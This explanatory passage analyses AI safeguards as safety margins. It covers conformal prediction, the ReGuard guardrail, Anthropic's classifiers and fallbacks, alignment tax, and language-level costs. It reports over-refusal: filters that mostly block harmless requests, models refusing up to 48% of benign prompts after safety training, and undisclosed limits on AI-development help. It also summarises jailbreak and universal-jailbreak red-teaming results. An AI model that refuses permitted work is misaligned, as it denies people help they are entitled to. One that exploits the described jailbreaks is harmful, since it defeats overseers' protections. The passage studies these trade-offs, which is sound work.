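A related approach takes the harm from each error into account. Adaptive conformal prediction widens the radius by the same amount after a near miss as after a serious violation. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, change the update to

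α_next = α + δ · (α_target − miss · (1 + β · severity))

where severity is 0 if the error caused no violation and 1 for the worst possible one. With a target of 5% and β = 4, it takes 19 hits to cancel a harmless miss and 59 to cancel a miss with a severity of 0.5.

This rule can allow smaller margins for the same limit on harm. In the long run, the average of miss · (1 + β · severity) is at most 5%. Severity is never more than 1, so average severity is at most 5% / (1 + 4) = 1%, as long as the planner can always keep the current margin. The ordinary rule would need a target of 1% to guarantee the same limit, and that target would apply to harmless misses too. In experiments, Wu and colleagues found fewer violations and less total harm with this rule than with the ordinary one. But the guarantee still covers only the long-run average, and the radius widens only after an error has exceeded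 it. That error may already have caused a violation, so the rule is unsuitable where a single violation would be catastrophic.

### Keeping the coverage valid

Choosing a set because it performs well can invalidate its coverage. A set may be small because it suits the task or because its calibration data happened to contain few large errors, and choosing by performance favours small sets in either case.

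In the earlier example with 100 calibration errors, one calibration in 20 gives a radius that misses more than 8.9% of new errors. If an engineer compares ten equally good kinds of set, with independent calibration errors, and keeps the one with the smallest radius, that set also has the highest miss rate. The chance that its miss rate exceeds 8.9% is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

Fresh calibration data solve this problem. The engineer splits her data and uses one part to choose the shape of the set and the other to calculate its size. The second part did not influence the choice, so its errors are exchangeable with future ones and the usual coverage holds. If the set grows when she recalculates it, its smaller size on the first part was due to chance. She could instead use all the data for both purposes and make the guarantee cover every candidate. With ten candidates, she would then need 104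 errors, rather than the 59 needed for one, to be 95% confident that a set sized by the largest error has a miss rate of at most 5%.

Zuliani and colleagues' method accounts for selection in a similar way, since its bound depends on how many sampled runs determined the final settings. For the cart, three of 1,000 runs did, and the violation rate was at most 4.1% with 99.9999% confidence. They then simulated 1,000 new runs, which had no influence on the tuning, without a violation. At the same confidence, this result implies a rate of at most 1.4%.

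Fresh data must also come from the system running with the new margin, because raising the furnace's target changes its errors. The engineer can raise the target in small steps and recalculate the margin from new errors after each increase.

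## Applying the method to language models

Language models, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT, often run with safeguards that resemble safety filters. A second model, called a classifier, scores each request and answer for danger, and the system refuses or responds differently when the score is too high. A cautious classifier also blocks some harmless requests, which lowers performance much as a safety margin does. Developers can measure that loss, but they have no calculation like the one that gave the furnace its margin of 0.2.

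### Matching the parts

| Part | Furnace | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint | Temperature of at most 1 | No detailed help with, for example, biological weapons |
| Monitor | Check of the predicted next temperature | Classifier that scores the request and the answer |
| Threshold | Limit moved inward by the margin | Score above which the system intervenes |
| Fallback | Highest safe heat | Refusal, or an answer from a less capable model |
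| Performance cost | Lost earnings | Harmless requests refused or answered less well, plus extra computing |

Lowering a classifier's threshold has the same effect as widening a margin, because the system then intervenes in more cases that would have been safe. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) uses the engineering term "safety margin" for requests that are very likely benign but that the classifier still blocks.

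### Guardrails that steer to a safe action

Most safeguards for language models respond to danger by refusing. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) point out that refusing can be dangerous when a model acts in the world. If a language model is driving a car fast towards an obstacle, a filter that only blocks the model's next command lets the car crash. They propose guardrails that replace a dangerous action with a safe one, as safety filters do in control theory.

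Their method starts from a function ℓ that measures the distance to failure. For a shopping agent, ℓ is the budget minus the total in the cart, so a $45 cart on a $50 budget is 5 away from failure. The safety value of a situation z is

V(z) = max over policies of [ min over all future steps of ℓ ]

V(z) is the smallest distance to failure under the policy that keeps that distance as large as possible. If V is negative, no policy can avoid a failure. Q(z, a) is the same quantity after a proposed action a. The guardrail allows an action if its Q is positive and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q, so Q supplies both the monitor and the fallback. Unusually, z consists of text recording what the agent has recently read and done.

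The researchers trained a one-billion-parameter language model, very small by current standards, to estimate Q by trial and error in a simulator. In the main test, this guardrail, called ReGuard, received a description of a car's position and the nearby obstacles and chose whether to turn left, turn right or go straight. Each policy in the table controlled the car for the whole run.

| Policy | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
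|---|---|---|
| Trained on the car's exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on another language model's safety ratings of single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, no extra training | 39.5% | 59.4% |

The policy in the first row approximates the informed optimum. ReGuard's success rate is 7.9 percentage points lower, which reflects both the limits of a text description and the limits of a small model's training. The GPT-5 result is a poor guide to what current models could do, because GPT-5 is a 2025 model and had almost no time to reason.

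ReGuard's monitor was too permissive. It rejected only 1% of the actions after which the best policy could still have kept the car safe, but it accepted 44% of the actions after which its own fallback failed. Requiring Q to exceed some positive number would add a safety margin against this error but also cause more interventions.

ReGuard was also tested as a filter for three other language models while they drove. For comparison, a version of Llama Guard, a well-known safety classifier, was trained to stop the simulation whenever it predicted a collision at the next step. This had the lowest failure rate, but no more runs reached the goal than without a filter, and a real car can't avoid a crash by ending a simulation. Adding a recovery policy hardly helped, because the classifier often warned too late for the car to steer away. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three models.

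The other two experiments are weaker evidence. In one, a shopping agent had to get its cart under $50 before checkout, and ReGuard succeeded from seven of eight starting carts. GPT-4o, a larger model without special training, also succeeded from seven, and three small models succeeded from four or five. In the other, ReGuard gave spoken-style advice to a simulated driver and raised the success rate from 44.9% to 64.2%, intervening in 62.1% of steps. With a driver who listened only to urgent-sounding advice, the rate rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. ReGuard received the correct action in advance, so this experiment tested only its ability to persuade the driver.

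All three tasks have a failure that a computer can measure and a simulator to practise in. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many kinds of agent lack reliable simulators, and that each guardrail covers only one fixed definition of failure. No simulator predicts the harm that a chatbot's answer may contribute to weeks later, through someone the system never observes.

### What Anthropic's classifiers cost

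Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers must block detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, even when a user tries a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's 2025 system refused 0.38% of real traffic and added 23% to computing costs, while the new system refused 0.05%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the new system's extra computing at about 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.

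The 0.05% comes from a month-long shadow deployment, in which the classifiers scored real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without affecting the answers. But the paper's own comparison gives the older design a refusal rate of 0.073%, about a fifth of the 0.38% quoted elsewhere:

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
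| Older design, rebuilt | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier for request and answer together | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The 2025 paper reported a refusal rate of 0.38% for the original system, whereas the 0.073% is for a version of the same design that Cunningham and colleagues built for the new study. They set its thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The final system refuses 87% less often than the original but only about 32% less often than the rebuilt version. It refuses more often than either intermediate system but uses less computation.

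The computing column also has its own baseline, the compute used by the older classifiers. It gives each set of classifiers' compute as a percentage of that baseline, excluding the compute used to run Claude. If the older classifiers added 23% to the compute used to run Claude, the final system adds 3.5% of that 23%, or 0.8%, which agrees with Anthropic's figure of about 1%.

A serious weakness here means a strategy that drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden test questions. Testers found one such strategy in about 198,000 attempts on the final system, and none that worked on all eight questions. One discovery is weak evidence for ranking the systems. If attempts were independent and the final system were exactly as weak as the rebuilt older one, testers would find at most one serious weakness about 12% of the time. If it were as weak as the two-stage cascade,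 the chance would be about 48%.

### Screening cheaply, then escalating

The saving comes from running an expensive classifier only on exchanges that a cheap one has flagged. Let c be the cheap classifier's cost as a share of the expensive one's, and f the share of traffic it passes on. Compared with running the expensive classifier on everything, the cost is

c + f

In the two-stage cascade, the first classifier uses about a third as much compute as the second and passes on about 10% of traffic, so the cascade uses about 0.43 times the compute of running the second classifier on all traffic. The final system replaces the first classifier with a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the protected model already computes while it writes. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one open model would take about 377,000 operations per token, or word fragment, while a small separate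 classifier would take about 8 billion. With the first stage's relative compute, c, close to zero and the fraction of traffic passed on, f, at 5.5%, the ratio falls to about 0.055. This is about an eighth of the cascade's compute, which matches the reduction the researchers report.

Escalation also makes false alarms less disruptive. Out of a million requests, the probe passes about 55,000 to the second classifier and the system refuses about 500, so more than 99% of the escalated exchanges go ahead. A false alarm from the probe usually adds some computation without blocking the answer, so the probe can use a low threshold. It needs one because the second classifier never checks exchanges that the probe misses.

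### How many harmless requests a filter blocks

Harmful requests may be so rare that a filter refusing only 0.05% of harmless requests still blocks mostly harmless ones. Suppose 10 of every million requests are harmful. The filter would block about 500 harmless requests, so even if it caught all ten harmful ones, 98% of the requests it blocked would be harmless. At the original system's refusal rate of 0.38%, it would block about 3,800 harmless requests.

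The filter in this example blocks 50 harmless requests for each harmful one it stops. It is worth running if stopping a harmful request prevents more harm than 50 refusals cause. That is easy to believe when the request is for help with a biological weapon, and much harder when it is for a mildly rude joke. If only one request in a million is harmful, the filter blocks 500 harmless requests for each harmful one it stops.

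The developer should choose the threshold using the number of harmless requests blocked for each additional harmful request caught, rather than the average. Suppose a lower threshold would catch nine of the ten harmful requests instead of eight, but block 1,500 harmless ones instead of 500. On average, it would block about 167 harmless requests per harmful request caught, but catching the ninth would mean blocking 1,000 more. This marginal figure serves as a shadow price, and the developer should lower the threshold only if stopping one more harmful request is worth that many refusals.

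### Falling back to another model

A false alarm does less harm if the user still gets an answer from a fallback model. In the June 2026 launch announcement for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic said that requests flagged by its classifiers would go to Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model, and that users would be told. The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its answers. If an answer from Fable 5 were worth 1 to the user and one from Opus 4.8 were worth 0.8, each false alarm would lose 0.2 with the fallback, compared with 1 for a refusal. The classifiers could then flag five times as many harmless requests for the same total loss.

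Anthropic set the safeguards cautiously and called them stricter than ideal. Most requests about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8. Fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure is not comparable with the 0.05% above, which is a share of single requests and covers a narrower range of topics. If each request independently had a 0.26% chance of a fallback, about 5% of 20-request sessions would include at least one. Long sessions also contain more material that could trigger the classifiers. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* notes that the checks for Claude Opus 5, a later model with similar safeguards, include files, search results and connected tools, any of which can trigger a fallback.

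The safeguards changed repeatedly after the launch. Fable 5 had also limited help with developing frontier AI without telling users. After researchers complained, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. Anthropic then temporarily suspended access to the model. *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* (Montti, 2026) reported that it returned on 1 July with a new classifier that might produce more false alarms. In August, Anthropic announced a retrained biology classifier that cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests, with Opus 5 as the new fallback. In September, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (Axios, 2026) reported that some users would see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

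An 85% reduction could come from a better classifier, which blocks fewer harmless requests while catching as many harmful ones, or from a more permissive threshold, which trades away some safety. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to exempt benign uses in more detail, and checked that it still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research. That favours the first explanation, but confirming it would require miss rates for both versions.

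No classifier can remove some of the remaining loss, because a vaccine researcher and an attacker may send the same request, and a classifier that sees only the text has to treat them alike. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug whose developers had to isolate toxic components of snake venom. Information about the user can distinguish such cases, so the company is setting up access programmes for vetted biologists. In the furnace example, vetting users corresponds to narrowing the range of *a*, while improving the classifier corresponds to faster feedback.

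Fallbacks also complicate performance tests. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's coding tool recorded each switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry, so evaluators had to search the logs to learn which model had done a task. Developers who use the model through their own software receive a refusal instead and can resend the request to another Claude model, as Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains. An evaluator who scores each refusal as a failed task will therefore measure a larger loss than one who sets up the retry, even with the same classifier.

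### Capability lost through safety training

A filter affects only the requests it flags, and its effect ends when the developer switches it off. Safety training changes the model itself, so it can weaken answers that no filter would flag. Researchers call this loss of performance the alignment tax, or safety tax.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define it as the drop in a model's score on general tests:

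tax = score before safety training − score after

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, measure reasoning ability and count any improvement as zero:

tax = max(0, score before − score after)

The second definition can give a positive tax from noise alone. Suppose safety training has no real effect, but chance raises half of the test scores by 2 points and lowers the other half by 2. The average tax is then 0 under the first definition, but 1 point under the second if the researcher applies it to each test separately.

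Both papers reduce the tax by changing the training updates. Each update moves the model's parameters in a direction that improves safety, and part of that movement may harm other abilities. Let g_s and g_r be the gradients of the safety loss and the reasoning loss. If their inner product is negative, the two goals conflict, and *SAVeR²* replaces g_s with

g_s − (⟨g_s, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²) · g_r

For g_s = (1, −0.5) and g_r = (0, 1), this gives (1, 0), which still improves safety and leaves reasoning unchanged if the step is small. Larger steps can do damage that the formula leaves out, so the proven bound on the total tax grows with the squares of the step sizes. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* removes the whole overlap between the safety update and a few general abilities, whether or not they conflict. It presents such conflicts as one of several causes of the tax, along with the choice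 of training data and badly calibrated refusals.

The *SAVeR²* experiments contain evidence on both sides. The table gives average scores on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge for three sizes of a DeepSeek reasoning model.

| Parameters | Before safety training | After five other methods | After *SAVeR²* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.9 | 43.5 to 46.0 | 47.4 |
| 7 billion | 65.5 | 60.0 to 63.5 | 64.8 |
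| 14 billion | 73.4 | 64.4 to 72.6 | 73.8 |

The other methods lowered the average score in 14 of 15 cases, by as much as 9 points, so a drop in performance is common. The drop also looks largely avoidable, since *SAVeR²* kept the average within a point of the original or raised it. The gain for the 14-billion-parameter model is too small to mean much. One of the tests has only 30 questions, and a single extra correct answer there adds 0.67 points to the average, which is more than the gain.

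Safety training caused almost no loss in mathematics and coding, but it made the model less willing to answer harmless requests. Before the training, the 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. After *SAVeR²* it refused 22.3%, and without special training on harmless examples it refused 47.7%. Adding those examples lowered its average safety score from 99.0 to 96.1.

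Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, intervened earlier, adding synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well to the text the model first learned from. These documents made up about 1% of the training data. The share of test questions on which the model chose the misaligned action fell from 45% to 9%, and from 40% to 6% on questions whose scenarios the documents did not cover. The average score on seven capability tests fell by at most 4 percentage points. The misalignment questions were multiple-choice and the model was small, so the results are only indirect evidence about how a deployed system would act.

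No theorem shows that safety training must reduce a language model's capability. A model is not at its best achievable performance before safety training, so the training can leave general scores unchanged or even improve them. The unfiltered driving policies also had room to improve, since a filtered policy outperformed them. The case for an unavoidable loss is strongest for requests that look the same whether or not the user means harm.

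### Who bears the cost

In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) measured how the loss of helpfulness from safety training varies between languages. They compared four open models with versions whose weights had been edited to remove the tendency to refuse. Both versions of each model responded to harmless requests that sound dangerous, in English and five other languages. Another model then chose the more helpful response in each pair, and the loss was measured as the share of pairs in which it preferred the unrestricted version.

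This baseline separates the effect of safety training from a model's general weakness in a language. Without ties, two equally helpful models would each win half the time, so a cost of 50% would mean no loss in helpfulness. Differences in cost between languages are therefore more informative than the cost in any one language.

For most of the models, the performance loss was larger in other languages than in English, and in many of those languages the training also gave less protection. Refusals explained most of the loss only for the requests closest to the boundary. On the other two sets, both versions refused about equally often, but the safety-trained model gave less practical and less complete answers, a loss that counting refusals would not detect.

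Qwen3 was an exception, with a cost of 57.4% in English and an average of 47.9% in four other languages. The researchers attribute the lower cost outside English to safety training that has little effect there, so those languages also have weaker protection. To check their method, they trained two versions of a smaller Qwen3 model that differed only in whether 20,000 training examples concerned safety. English again had the highest cost, at 57.9% against 41.6%. This supports the method, but the test reproduced only the exception and did not check the more common pattern.

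### Where the analogy fails

The furnace's margin is a distance in degrees, but a classifier's score has no such unit. A request that scores 0.1 below the threshold may be one changed word away from a dangerous request. Pandya and colleagues could use a distance because the failures they studied were collisions and overspent budgets. Researchers don't agree on a common test for harmful advice. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies and found no single protocol that covers the different aspects of safety and that developers apply consistently to the leading models.

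They also point out that an attack's measured success rate depends on who judges the answers and how many attempts the attacker gets. If each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once, so two evaluators could report 0.5% and 39% for the same system.

The furnace's margin also relied on a disturbance of at most 0.05, and text has no comparable bound. An uncertainty set that contained every possible request would include harmful requests that look exactly like harmless ones, so a filter that was safe for the whole set would have to refuse nearly everything. The theorem that training with a perfect filter reduces performance no more than the constraint itself does not help here, because it assumes a known set of safe actions.

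Probabilistic guarantees fail for another reason. Conformal coverage requires future errors to be exchangeable with past ones, but attackers, unlike the disturbances to a furnace, search for cases that past data did not cover. In Anthropic's tests, the first Constitutional Classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic reports that when it then invited people to break the system, participants found one universal jailbreak, a strategy that works across many forbidden questions. An average success rate of 4.4% gives no protection against someone who has found such a strategy and keeps using it.

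### What can still be calculated

A developer can still compare a filtered model against a clear baseline. Anthropic has an unusually good baseline because Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some of the safeguards lifted. Running the same harmless tasks on both would measure how much those safeguards reduce performance, including weaker answers that a count of fallbacks would miss.

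The refusal rate on ordinary traffic is also easy to estimate, since most users are not trying to mislead the classifier. If a filter flags 500 of a million independent requests, the 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from about 0.046% to 0.054%. Almost all of those flags are false alarms when harmful requests are as rare as 10 in a million. The miss rate is much harder to estimate, because a filter that catches ten harmful requests out of ten could still have a miss rate as high as 26%, the same bound that ten clean test runs give.

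Such estimates apply only to the traffic they come from. Cunningham and colleagues set both the rebuilt older design and the single classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, but on Anthropic's traffic the older design refused 0.073% and the single classifier refused 0.038%. A developer therefore has to measure the refusal rate again when the users, the model or the filter changes.

With a fixed set of harmful test requests, the developer can also plot harmless requests blocked against harmful ones missed at different thresholds. This trade-off curve shows how many more harmless requests a stricter threshold would block. The developer can compare two classifiers fairly by setting both to the same miss rate on the harmful requests. The curve covers only known attacks, so after testers find a new one, the developer has to add it to the set and recalculate the curve.
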